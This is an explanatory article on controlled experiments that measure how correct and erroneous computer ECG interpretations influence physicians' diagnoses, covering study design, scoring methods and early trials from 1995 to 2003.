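# Experiments that test how wrong computer readings change physicians' interpretation of electrocardiograms

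## The computer's printed diagnosis and why its influence needs an experiment

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, made by a machine called an electrocardiograph through electrodes on the skin. It is the most common diagnostic procedure for the heart, and doctors use it to diagnose heart attacks, rhythm disorders and many other conditions. Most electrocardiographs also contain software that analyses the recording and prints a diagnosis beside it, usually before any physician has looked at it. These computer diagnoses are often right but sometimes wrong. A small number of controlled experiments have measured how right and wrong computer diagnoses affect physicians' own readings.

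The standard recording has 12 leads. A lead is a pair of electrodes, or one electrode and a combination of others, together with the tracing of the voltage between them. A technician attaches ten electrodes, four to the limbs and six across the chest, and the machine uses them to produce the 12 leads, each a different view of the same heartbeats. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007) explains that the voltage at any point on the body is what remains after electrical forces pulling in different directions partly cancel out. An abnormality can therefore be plain in one lead and invisible in another.

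Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of deflections. The P wave marks the activation of the atria, the two upper chambers. The QRS complex, tall and narrow, marks the activation of the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood out of the heart. The T wave marks the ventricles' electrical recovery.

A reader looks first at the rhythm. A P wave before every QRS complex, at regular intervals, usually means sinus rhythm, the normal rhythm. QRS complexes at irregular intervals with no P waves suggest atrial fibrillation, in which the atria quiver instead of contracting. The reader then checks conduction, the path of the impulse through the heart muscle. A QRS complex that lasts too long suggests that the impulse is travelling around a block. Signs of a blocked artery appear mainly in the ST segment, between the QRS complex and the T wave. When this segment rises above the baseline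 in neighbouring leads, a coronary artery may have closed, and the patient may need urgent treatment to reopen it. Cardiologists call this an ST-elevation myocardial infarction, or STEMI.

The printed report also has text, which gives measurements (heart rate, the length of the main intervals, and the overall direction, or "axis", of the electrical activity) and then diagnostic statements such as "sinus rhythm", "left axis deviation" or "inferior infarct". Some manufacturers also print the reason for a diagnosis. In Mortara Instrument's *Physician's Guide*, each statement consists of a diagnosis and an optional reason.

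### From measurements to a statement

Kligfield and colleagues describe five steps by which conventional software reaches its diagnosis. First, it samples and filters the signal. Second, it finds the heartbeats, sets aside the odd ones and forms an average or median beat for each lead. It then locates where each wave begins and ends, measures heights and durations, and finally classifies the result. In the last step, the Philips program also takes in the patient's age and sex before selecting statements from its stored list.

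The simplest rules are single thresholds. In ZOLL's *12SL Wave Measurement*, an axis below −30 degrees counts as left axis deviation and an axis above 90 degrees as right axis deviation. Other rules combine several measurements. GE's brochure for its *Marquette 12SL* program lists four published criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. One adds the depth of a wave in the first chest lead to the height of the taller of two waves recorded on the left side of the chest. If a tracing meets any of the four, the program includes that criterion's name in parentheses with the diagnosis.

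Rules like these apply a fixed cut-off to a continuous measurement, so two recordings of the same patient can fall on opposite sides of it. Statistical programs reduce this effect by estimating a probability from a database of well-documented cases. Kligfield and colleagues judge them more reproducible than the older rule-based programs, although they may also end with a cut-off. Some newer programs use deep learning, which learns patterns from large collections of recordings.

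Errors can arise before the software applies any diagnostic rule. Moving a chest electrode by as little as 2 cm can cause important diagnostic errors, particularly about hypertrophy and infarcts at the front of the heart. Kligfield and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than two thirds of routinely placed chest electrodes were within 1.25 inches of the correct position, and another in which misplacement changed the computer statement in up to 6% of recordings. A European group also found in 1985 that measurements from ten standard systems differed enough to change the diagnosis. The software generally has no information about the patient's symptoms either, which matter a great deal when interpreting an ambiguous ST segment.

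The computer's error rate depends heavily on which tracings one counts. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* reported an error rate of about 39% among 526 patients. The field does not treat the printed diagnosis as final. Kligfield and colleagues require "physician overreading" of every computer report, meaning that a physician reads the tracing and confirms or changes the computer's statement. *Computer interpreted electrocardiograms* (2017), a review, also requires this and asks that the reader be experienced.

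This safeguard works best if the physician interprets the electrocardiogram independently of the computer's statement, which may not be possible for a physician who has already seen it.

### Automation bias

Researchers who studied pilots and cockpit automation named the problem automation bias. Mosier and colleagues, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, define it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on the machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence and weighing it. They then make errors of commission, when they act on wrong advice that other available information contradicts, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

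*Will You Tell Them When They Are Wrong?*, a 2025 article on automation in cardiology, gives ECG examples of two kinds of error. In one, a clinician reports a finding they cannot confidently see on the tracing because they assume the software reads it better. In the other, a clinician stops examining ST segments properly and overlooks an elevation that the software did not flag. In practice, one wrong statement can cause both errors at once, and the distinction then matters little. If the software prints "normal ECG" above a tracing with raised ST segments, a physician who agrees has accepted a wrong diagnosis and missed a heart attack.

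In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka described an experiment that shows what is needed to measure the effect. Eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events, of which students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though Skitka's team had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid was not always right. Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89, compared with about 84 for students without it.

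The finding about missed events is more solid than the one about wrong directives, because both groups faced the same six events. The wrong directives had no such comparison, since students without the aid had no advice to follow. ECGs make the comparison easier, because a physician who sees no computer statement can still misread a healthy person's ECG as showing an infarction, and an experimenter can count how often that happens.

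Skitka separated two explanations for why people follow wrong advice. They may never look at the other evidence, or they may see it and discount it. Two physicians could sign the same wrong diagnosis for these different reasons, and counting right and wrong answers would not reveal which reason applied to each.

### Why patient records cannot settle the question

Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 23 clinicians in the UK. Most did not trust the computer statement, and some had learned in training to ignore it. But one junior doctor recalled a printout that carried the word STEMI: "for the life of me, I could not see the STEMI". The doctor was terrified, and so was evidently not ignoring the printout. In *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, several physicians considered the software reliable for normal ECGs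 and for certain intervals. Interviews like these show physicians' attitudes reasonably well, but they are poor evidence of how a physician would have read a particular ECG without the printout.

Hospital records look more promising, if only because there are so many of them. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025) compared the computer's version of 159,630 reports at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles with the version physicians signed. The physicians changed 31.3% of the reports and left the rest as printed.

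When a physician leaves the computer's statement unchanged, the record doesn't show whether the computer influenced the reading. The statement may have been right, and the physician would have written the same thing alone. It may have been wrong, and the physician would have made the same mistake alone. Or it may have been wrong, and the physician accepted it but would otherwise have read the tracing correctly. The computer did harm only in the last case. Changed reports are ambiguous too. Chiu and colleagues counted any difference in wording as a modification, and they compared the two texts with each other, without a separate reference diagnosis to establish which was right.

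Trends in the records also have more than one possible explanation. Physicians changed 42.2% of reports in 2011–12 but only 18.4% in 2023, and the hospital moved to newer versions of the software over that period. Better software could explain the fall, and Chiu and colleagues suggest it as a likely cause, but so could physicians growing used to agreeing with the computer. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, while those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. This suggests deference among the less experienced, but the two groups may have been reading different kinds of tracings.

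A physician's failure to correct a wrong computer diagnosis is only limited evidence that the computer influenced the physician. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a study of Swedish primary care, physicians left 36 of 89 false diagnoses uncorrected, but some of them might have misread the tracings anyway. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* reports median accuracies of 42% for medical students and 74.9% for cardiologists reading tracings with no computer involved.

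Suppose that 40 of 100 physicians sign a wrong computer statement. The statement misled only five of them if the other 35 would have made the same mistake without it, but it misled 35 if only five would have. The records would show 40 errors in both cases. More records would not help, because where the machine prints a statement on every tracing, nobody records a reading made without one.

### Planted errors and the machine's own errors

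An experiment can show how physicians would read the same tracing without the computer's statement. Researchers take a tracing with an established reference diagnosis, usually one that cardiologists have agreed on, and have physicians interpret it with no computer statement, with a correct one or with a wrong one. For a tracing of atrial fibrillation, some physicians might see no statement, others "atrial fibrillation" and others "sinus rhythm". The unaided readings show how hard the tracing is to interpret. If researchers assign the versions at random, or have the same physicians read more than one version with enough time in between, a consistent difference between the unaided readings and the others is the effect of the statement.

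The same design works outside cardiology. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%, both compared with no advice. Such comparisons are less common than they should be. *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, found that few studies of automation bias reported whether the effect was statistically significant against a control condition.

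The experiments differ in where the wrong diagnosis comes from. Some use planted errors, which are false diagnoses that the experimenters write and attach to the tracings. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues removed the machines' printed diagnoses from 100 tracings and supplied their own, half of them deliberately wrong. Planting errors lets experimenters show the same tracing with a correct diagnosis to one reader and a false one to another, so differences in difficulty between tracings do not affect the comparison.

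Planting diagnoses makes an experiment less realistic. Real software might never print the planted diagnosis for that tracing, and the experimenter decides how often the "computer" is wrong. Novotny and colleagues concede that their rate of exactly one half may not match the accuracy of real equipment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, raises a similar objection to a mammography experiment that used simulated suggestions instead of a deployed product, and so measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is a computer's advice.

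Other experiments avoid artificial errors by using ones the software actually made. Researchers find tracings that the software misread and show readers its unaltered statement. But software does not fail at random. If it fails mostly on noisy or borderline tracings, which physicians also find hard, comparing tracings that have correct statements with tracings that have wrong ones would mix the computer's influence with the difficulty of the tracings. Separating the two requires unaided readings of the same misread tracings.

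It is not obvious whether a planted error on an easy tracing or the software's own error on a hard one should reduce readers' accuracy more. Readers usually interpret an easy tracing correctly without help, so a false diagnosis can lower their accuracy a lot, but they also have a good chance of seeing that it is absurd. A false diagnosis on a hard tracing is more believable, but many readers would have missed the right one anyway.

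## How the experiments are built and what they measure

Each experiment needs a set of tracings, a reference diagnosis for each tracing, computer readings to print beside the tracings, physicians to interpret them, and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers have made these choices differently, and the choices affect the results. If accuracy falls much more in one experiment than in another, the difference may be due mostly to the design rather than to the physicians.

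### Tracings and reference diagnoses

The simplest way to choose tracings is to use those of consecutive patients. *Potential Benefits Of A Computer ECG Interpretation System For Primary Care Physicians* (Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues, 1989) used 115 tracings from patients admitted consecutively to a family practice service in Florida. Such a series contains computer errors in about the same proportions as doctors on that service would see, but few dangerous ones. Only 8 of the 115 tracings showed a probable or definite acute heart attack.

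Other experimenters have chosen their tracings to make sure that enough of the computer readings were wrong. Martínez Losas, Higueras Nafría and colleagues (2016), in *Influencia de la interpretación computarizada en la lectura del electrocardiograma*, used twelve tracings, six that the computer had read correctly and six that it had misread. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) reports an experiment with a single tracing. Using only one keeps the task short enough for a teaching conference, but the result may hold only for that tracing.

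Experimenters then have to establish what each tracing really shows. Evidence outside the ECG can confirm a few findings, as when an autopsy shows an old infarct. Most disorders of rhythm and conduction leave no such evidence, so experimenters rely on experts, who often disagree. The two experts in the Florida experiment agreed on every finding in only 25 of the 115 tracings. Most of their disagreements had no clinical importance, and many came from differing terms and criteria (cardiologists have proposed more than 30 sets of criteria for left ventricular hypertrophy alone). In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians gave the same initial interpretation for 71% of tracings. Researchers therefore usually have two or three cardiologists settle on a reference diagnosis together.

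The cardiologists who set the reference diagnosis should not see the computer's analysis. When Grauer and colleagues showed it to their experts, the experts changed their readings of 39% of the tracings, and 79% of the changes brought them closer to the computer's analysis. A panel that sees the printout could include some of the computer's errors in the reference diagnosis, and readers who repeated those errors would then be scored as correct.

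### Preparing the statements

Readers' opinion of the source matters, whether experimenters plant the errors or use the machine's own. Readers who expect a reliable machine will probably check it less than readers who have noticed that every second statement is wrong. In *Tell Me or Show Me?*, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) gave physicians only correct diagnoses, modelled on the output of their hospital's ECG machine, and told them that a very good but not perfect algorithm had produced the diagnoses. In the mammography experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility before the wrong ones began.

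### Assigning readers to conditions

In a parallel-group experiment, one group reads the tracings with computer statements, a different group reads them without, and the researchers compare the groups' scores. Martínez Losas and colleagues randomised 123 doctors at the start of an ECG course, 67 to a questionnaire without statements and 56 to one with them. In the single-tracing experiment, residents (physicians in specialist training) took a handout from a concealed stack in which some copies had a wrong statement and the others had none.

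In a parallel design, no physician reads the same tracing twice, so memory and practice cannot distort the comparison. But one group may contain better readers than the other. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely in large groups, but physicians differ so much in ECG skill that small groups can easily end up unequal.

In a crossover experiment, each reader works in both conditions. Researchers compare each reader's aided score with the same reader's unaided score, which accounts for differences in skill and means they need fewer readers. But readers may do better the second time because they remember the tracings or have had practice. Novotny and colleagues left four weeks between rounds and gave no feedback until the end. Half of their readers began with the unaided round and half with the round that had one statement per tracing. If practice adds five points to whichever round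 comes second, it raises the aided score for half of the readers and the unaided score for the other half, so the two effects cancel in the average.

When every participant reads the tracings without the computer's report first, the effect of practice can be mistaken for an effect of the computer. In *Impact of computer interpreted ECGs*, 892 participants read 30 tracings without the report and then the same 30 with it, so any improvement from having seen the tracings before is attributed to the computer. Varying the order only partly solves this problem. A reader who sees a wrong statement in the first round may still remember it in the unaided round, which would lower the baseline accuracy and make the harm look smaller than it is.

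A third design rotates the tracings through the conditions. Grundgeiger and colleagues divided nine tracings among three conditions, so that each physician read three tracings in each condition and never saw the same tracing twice. Across physicians, each tracing appeared equally often in every condition. Three tracings give a very rough measure of any one physician, so only the averages over many physicians are informative.

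In the Florida experiment, the physicians first wrote down an unaided reading, then received the computer's analysis and could change their answer. This sequential design shows changes of mind directly, but in practice the computer's analysis is usually on the page before the physician starts. Grauer and colleagues suspected that some readers defended an answer they had already committed to. If so, a sequential experiment understates the computer's influence on physicians who see its analysis first.

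Sequential designs also let researchers take the cases a reader first answered correctly and calculate the share that the reader got wrong after receiving false advice. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) applied this measure to AI agents reading radiology images. A study of physicians would need a control group that rereads the tracings without a computer statement, because people also change their answers spontaneously. Earlier studies cited in the Florida paper found that the variability between one reader's own interpretations was 10 to 20%. Without the control group, some of that variability would be wrongly attributed to the computer.

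### Answer formats and guessing

Readers can write a diagnosis in their own words, confirm or reject the computer's diagnosis, or choose from a list. The expected score from guessing depends on the format. The table shows this score for a reader who picks at random, with every option on the form equally likely.

| Answer format | Correct statement shown | Wrong statement shown | No statement |
|---|---|---|---|
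| Free text | about 0% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Confirm, or reject and write a diagnosis | 50% | about 0% | not possible |
| Confirm or reject only | 50% | 50% | not possible |
| Choose from four diagnoses | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If 40% of readers recognise the diagnosis on a tracing and the rest guess, the group scores 40% with free-text answers. If they choose from four diagnoses instead, a quarter of the remaining 60% also get it right by luck, which raises the score to 55% without improving anybody's reading. The list also makes real effects look smaller. If a wrong computer statement reduced the share who recognise the diagnosis from 40% to 20%, the score with the list would fall from 55% to 40%, which is 15 points instead of 20.

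Confirm-or-reject answers inflate scores when the computer's statement is correct but not when it is wrong. Suppose 40% of readers know the diagnosis, so the group would score 40% without the computer, and anyone who rejects the statement must write their own diagnosis. When the statement is correct, the 40% who know confirm it and half of the others confirm it by guessing, so the score is 70%. When the statement is wrong, the 40% who know reject it and write the right answer, but the others either confirm it or write a wrong diagnosis of their own, so the score is 40%. Correct statements therefore seem to help by 30 points and wrong ones seem to do no harm, although no reader has learned anything or been persuaded to abandon a correct diagnosis. The score falls below 40% only if readers who would have been right alone accept the wrong diagnosis.

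Free text doesn't remove this problem entirely, since a reader can copy the printed statement, but it encourages copying less than a tick-box does. Grauer and colleagues expected more agreement when physicians say whether they agree with the computer than when researchers compare the physicians' written readings with the computer's. Changing the answer format within an experiment therefore makes the results harder to interpret. In the experiment by Novotny and colleagues, readers wrote their diagnoses in the unaided round, confirmed or replaced the computer's diagnosis in another, and chose from four diagnoses in the last, so differences between rounds may partly reflect the answer format.

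*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) gives another argument for free text. It objects that accept-or-reject measures miss partial reliance, where a clinician uses only some of a system's advice. An ECG reader, for example, might accept the computer's rhythm diagnosis but reject its diagnosis of an infarct. The paper recommends that clinicians in radiology experiments write their diagnoses as free text, as they would for a real patient.

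### Marking the answers

When participants answer in free text, a marker must decide how to score answers that are partly right. Martínez Losas and colleagues listed the possible answers before the course and gave each a value from 0 to 2, with only a 2 counting as a correct diagnosis. Setting the values in advance stops the marker from adjusting the standard after seeing the results. In the experiment by Grundgeiger and colleagues, an anaesthetist gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 point without knowing which condition it came from. This guards against marking an answer more harshly because it repeats a wrong statement.

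In the study by Novotny and colleagues, two cardiologists graded the answers as correct, almost correct, incorrect or dangerously incorrect. One tracing showed an acute infarct in the side wall of the heart together with right bundle branch block, a delay in the impulse to the right ventricle. Naming both was correct, naming only the infarct was almost correct, and naming only the block was dangerously incorrect, because the patient might then go without urgent treatment. A right-or-wrong score doesn't distinguish dangerous mistakes from others, and the accuracy figure depends on whether "almost correct" counts as right.

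Even a careful diagnostic score does not measure what the physician does next. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that wrong advice can still lead a clinician to order a test or arrange prompt follow-up, which may help the patient. A few ECG experiments have also recorded treatment choices.

### Harm, benefit and agreement with the error

Three quantities summarise the results. Accuracy is the percentage of readings that match the reference diagnosis. Within each formula, all the readings are of the same tracings.

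- Benefit = accuracy with a correct statement − accuracy with no statement
- Harm = accuracy with no statement − accuracy with a wrong statement
- Agreement with the error = 100 × readings that give the computer's wrong diagnosis ÷ all readings

Benefit and harm are measured in percentage points. If accuracy falls from 60% unaided to 45% with a wrong computer statement, the harm is 15 percentage points, which is a relative fall of 25%. A published "drop" may be in percentage points or relative, and it may be measured from unaided readings or from readings with a correct computer statement. *Automation bias in medicine* (Bond, Novotny and colleagues, 2018) reports drops of 43.20% and 58.95% for two groups of trainees. These count as harm only if they are percentage points measured from unaided readings.

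Physicians may make the same error without seeing the computer's statement, so researchers also need to measure how often this happens in unaided readings. Only the increase when the statement is shown can be attributed to the computer. Novotny and colleagues report that their two groups agreed with 30.7% and 42.3% of the wrong statements, but give no matching figures for unaided readings.

The baseline has to come from the same tracings because the ones a machine misreads are not a random sample. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, wrong diagnoses were more frequent in patients over 60, and false diagnoses of ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart muscle) were associated with body mass index and with enlarged heart chambers that the software had missed. The misread tracings were also harder for the doctors whom Martínez Losas and colleagues tested in Madrid. Those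 who saw no computer statements were right in 54.7% of their readings when the machine had read the tracing correctly, and in 35.8% when it had misread it.

Misread tracings can also be easy for people. The software in the Florida experiment gave no strong indication of acute infarction or ischaemia on three of the eight heart attack tracings, while the primary care physicians overlooked none of the eight. In a comparison between correct and wrong statements on different tracings, the gap in accuracy breaks down as follows:

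Gap = benefit on the correctly read tracings + harm on the misread tracings + difference in unaided accuracy between the two sets

The last term can be positive or negative, and measuring it requires unaided readings of both sets. It is zero when experimenters plant errors on the same tracings, but the gap is still the sum of benefit and harm.

### An invented example

In an invented experiment, 300 physicians in three equal groups read the same tracing from a patient with pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. Pericarditis can raise the ST segments, so readers may mistake it for a heart attack. One group sees no computer statement, one sees the correct statement "pericarditis", and one sees the wrong statement "acute infarct".

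| Diagnosis the reader gives | No statement | "Pericarditis" (correct) | "Acute infarct" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pericarditis | 50 | 80 | 42 |
| Acute infarct | 20 | 8 | 50 |
| Anything else | 30 | 12 | 8 |

The benefit of a correct statement is 80 − 50 = 30 points, and the harm of a wrong one is 50 − 42 = 8 points. A researcher who had only the two groups with statements would find a gap of 80 − 42 = 38 points. Attributing the whole gap to the wrong statement would overstate its harm almost fivefold, because 30 of the 38 points come from the benefit of the correct statement.

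*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Every mammogram carried a suggestion. Without unaided readings for comparison, the experiment cannot show how much of the fall of about 60 points came from losing the help of a correct suggestion and how much came from being misled by a wrong one.

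Agreement with the error tells another story in the invented experiment. It rises from 20% to 50%, far more than accuracy falls. Every reading is either correct, the computer's mistake or some other mistake, so the numbers must balance:

Harm = rise in agreement with the error − fall in other mistakes = 30 − 22 = 8 points

Most of the extra "acute infarct" answers replaced other wrong answers, so the wrong statement influenced many readers but caused a net loss of only eight correct diagnoses. In a more extreme case, agreement with the statement could rise steeply while accuracy stayed the same. The statement could still do harm, because an accuracy score counts every wrong diagnosis equally, whatever its consequences. A physician who wrongly diagnoses a heart attack may send the patient for an urgent procedure, while one who wrongly calls the tracing normal may send the patient home.

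The example also shows why small experiments detect influence more easily than harm. With 100 different physicians in each group, the estimated harm of 8 points has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −6 to 22, so chance alone could explain it. The interval for the rise in agreement is about 17 to 43 points, well above zero. If ten physicians each read ten tracings instead, the 100 readings per condition would usually be less informative, because one weak reader or one odd tracing would affect ten of them.

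An average can also hide opposite effects on different readers. Roy and colleagues cite Povyakalo and colleagues' study of computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious spots on an image. The software raised sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities that readers caught, by 0.016 among the least discriminating readers and lowered it by 0.145 among the six most discriminating.

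## The first trials, from Minnesota clinics to Pittsburgh residents

Between 1995 and 2003, four groups of researchers had doctors read tracings with and without the statements that ordinary ECG software had produced. The wrong statements were errors the software had made, not ones the researchers had planted, so the researchers had less control over how many there were and which tracings had them. The readers were primary care physicians in Minnesota, cardiologists, junior doctors in an emergency department and residents in Pittsburgh.

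### Uncommon diagnoses and erroneous reports in Minnesota

Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, recruited 40 family physicians and general internists from clinics in and around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Each physician worked through ten vignettes (short written cases drawn from real patient visits), each with an ECG. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also received the computer's report on each ECG, and the other half did not. Everyone judged the same ten cases, so a difference between the groups cannot be due to one group having harder tracings.

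The physicians with reports agreed more often with the clinical diagnosis in the original case. Much of the gain came from two vignettes in which the diagnosis was uncommon and the report mentioned it. This is consistent with the report working partly as a reminder. Family physicians may not think of a condition they rarely see, but may well recognise it on the tracing after reading its name in the report. A reminder helps less with a common condition, because the physician has already thought of it. However, this explanation rests on only two vignettes, which may have had something else in common.

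When the computer reports were wrong, physicians who saw them were also more likely to give diagnoses that matched them than physicians who read the same tracings without reports. The reports must therefore have caused some of the agreement.

The vignettes also gave physicians the patient's symptoms and history, which the software did not have. A physician could use these to reach the right answer despite a wrong computer statement, or could read the ECG correctly and still misdiagnose the patient. Neither can happen in a test that uses tracings alone and scores physicians against a cardiologist's reading. This makes the Minnesota design closer to an ordinary consultation but a less direct measure of how a computer statement changes the reading of the tracing.

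Hillson and colleagues concluded that the effects were not all favourable and called for an evaluation in actual practice. Such evidence remained scarce. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of research on physicians' and computers' readings, noted that most proposed standards for ECG competence were based on consensus, not on clinical trials that included patient outcomes.

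### Cardiologists and matched pairs

In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making*, Brailer, Kroch and Pauly (1997) studied cardiologists, who know far more about ECGs than family physicians do and might therefore gain less from a printed diagnosis. Twenty-two cardiologists each read 80 tracings, and the analysis covered 1,745 of the 1,760 readings. Readings made with computer statements matched the expert benchmark significantly better than those made without them, and had no more false positives (abnormalities that a reader reports but the benchmark does not contain).

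The design has a weakness that the Minnesota trial avoided. The 80 tracings formed 40 pairs, matched for their clinical features, and only one tracing in each pair had a computer statement. The aided and unaided readings were therefore of different tracings. Two tracings can both show an old infarct and a conduction block, but the infarct may be obvious on one and doubtful on the other. If the same member of each pair carried the statement for every cardiologist, any such difference in difficulty would look like an effect of the computer. Small differences should partly average out over 40 pairs. Brailer and colleagues also used regression to adjust for possible biases, but regression can adjust only for what the researchers measured.

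The result about false positives is reassuring only about the average. Cardiologists may avoid some false positives because the computer's statement is correct and report others because it is wrong. If slightly more were avoided than added, the overall rate would stay level or fall even though some wrong statements had misled readers. Brailer and colleagues also combined the results into aggregate scores, which could hide such errors. Depending on the weights, a reader who picks up two minor findings from the printout but also accepts a false infarct may score higher than without the printout.

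The trial is good evidence that cardiologists did better on tracings like these with the software of the time than without it. The main comparison did not separate correct statements from wrong ones, so the trial gives no evidence that cardiologists resisted the software's errors.

### Reading time

Both trials measured how long the doctors took. In Minnesota, physicians with reports spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG, averaging about 45 seconds instead of 60. The cardiologists in the other trial saved a similar proportion, 28%, although the two trials had different readers, designs and tracings.

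How much the time saved matters depends on how many tracings a doctor reads. At 15 seconds each, a family physician who reads four tracings in a day saves one minute, while a cardiologist who reads 80 saves 20. GE HealthCare's *The Role of an ECG Interpretation Algorithm* cites a review for a saving of "up to 28%" among experienced readers, apparently the same number. In the trial, however, 28% was the average, not the maximum, and it came from 1990s software.

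Shorter reading times are ambiguous evidence of automation bias. Readers will finish sooner if they let the printed statement replace their own search of the tracing, but also if they check the statement properly and find it right, since confirming a diagnosis takes less work than finding one. Some of the time saved may also come from writing less, because a reader who agrees with a printed list has less to add.

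Comparing reading times for correct and wrong computer statements could help tell these explanations apart. Readers should slow down when the statement conflicts with the tracing only if they are checking one against the other. The nearest evidence comes from Brailer and colleagues, who found that computer statements saved the most time on tracings with many unambiguous diagnoses. That would fit if cardiologists kept looking when a tracing was doubtful, but the clerical explanation fits just as well, because tracings with many diagnoses also take the longest to write up.

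Even a clear answer would not show whether misled readers had overlooked the contrary evidence or had seen it and discounted it. A physician could do either in 45 seconds, which is enough time to glance at all 12 leads.

### Junior doctors who made little use of good reports

After these two trials, Corabian (2002) still listed it as undetermined whether computer interpretation made physicians more accurate or saved them time. Her report, *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations*, reviewed the literature from 1994 to April 2001 for health authorities in Alberta. It covered the routine examination of healthy adults, a narrower use than either trial had tested.

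Meanwhile, a trial in an emergency department had produced a more discouraging result. In *Do computer generated ECG reports improve interpretation by accident and emergency senior house officers?*, Goodacre, Webster and Morris (2001) asked ten senior house officers, a junior grade of hospital doctor, to interpret 50 tracings each, 25 with the computer's report and 25 without. Two experienced clinicians supplied the reference diagnoses.

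| | With report (250 readings) | Without report (250 readings) | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major errors | 46 (18.4%) | 56 (22.4%) | 0.64 (0.36 to 1.14) |
| Completely correct | 104 (41.6%) | 91 (36.4%) | 1.43 (0.88 to 2.33) |

The odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome when doctors had the report by the odds when they did not, so a value of 1 means no difference. Both results favour the reports, but neither is statistically significant (p = 0.13 and p = 0.15). The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 0.78 for major errors, compared with the published 0.64, so the published figure presumably adjusts for differences between doctors or tracings.

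The trial was too small to show that the reports did nothing. The interval for major errors runs from a reduction in the odds of almost two thirds to an increase of 14%. With a starting error rate of 22.4%, that means a rate between roughly 9% and 25%. An 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 22.4% to 18.4% would require about 1,600 independent readings in each condition, more than six times as many as Goodacre and colleagues had.

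The software made major errors on two of the 50 tracings (4%), while doctors who had its report made major errors in 18.4% of their readings. Copying every report would have cut their major errors by more than three quarters on these tracings. The software's true error rate is uncertain because there were only 50 tracings, but even the top of its 95% confidence interval, 13.5%, is below these doctors' rate.

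The machine's two errors also cannot account for many of the doctors' mistakes. If about half of the ten doctors saw the report on each tracing, only about ten of the 250 aided readings involved a report with a major error. Even if the doctor accepted the error every time, that would explain only ten of the 46 major errors, and the other 36 would have come from readings where the report contained no major error. At most, all ten doctors could have seen both wrong reports, which would still leave 26 major errors unexplained.

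So the main problem in this trial was that doctors relied too little on the computer. They may have distrusted the reports, as most of the clinicians interviewed by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues did, or they may have been unsure what some of the terms meant. Either reason would be understandable, since the doctors had no way of knowing that this machine was right 96% of the time. Goodacre and colleagues advised junior doctors to keep seeking expert senior help with difficult ECGs.

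The computer made a major error on only two tracings, so the trial could not measure harm. When a computer is fairly accurate, an experiment that relies on the computer's own errors needs either a very large set of tracings or a way to select the ones it misread.

### Right and wrong statements in Pittsburgh

Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003), in *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error*, focused their experiment on the computer's wrong statements. They worked at the University of Pittsburgh and cited all three earlier trials. In a crossover design, thirty residents read tracings from a set of 23. The researchers scored each finding separately, so on a tracing with atrial fibrillation and an old infarct, for example, a reader could get one right and miss the other.

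| | No statement | Statement shown | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all findings | 48.9% | 55.4% | +6.5 |
| Accuracy where the computer was right | 53.1% | 68.1% | +15.0 |
| Accuracy where the computer was wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% | −8.4 |
| Agreement with the error | 34.6% | 67.7% | +33.1 |

The residents' unaided accuracy was a little low, but not unusually so. A later systematic review of 78 studies found a pooled accuracy of 56% for residents, according to a summary in NEJM Journal Watch. The Pittsburgh tracings may have been somewhat harder than usual, or the marking may have been stricter.

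Overall, the computer statements helped. The gain of 6.5 points is close to the 5.2-point rise in completely correct readings among Goodacre's junior doctors, although the two scores measure different things. The emergency trial was too small to rule out chance, so the two trials do not really conflict.

Correct statements raised accuracy by 15.0 points, and wrong statements lowered it by an estimated 8.4 points (p = 0.131). If wrong statements had no effect, about 13 in 100 such experiments would still show a difference at least that large in either direction by chance, and researchers conventionally want fewer than 5. The 95% confidence interval for the harm, calculated from the p-value, is roughly −2.5 to 19 points. The trial is therefore compatible with no harm, and also with harm larger than the benefit of a correct statement. The interval is wide partly because wrong statements affected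 only some of the readings, of which there were at most 690 per condition (30 residents and 23 tracings).

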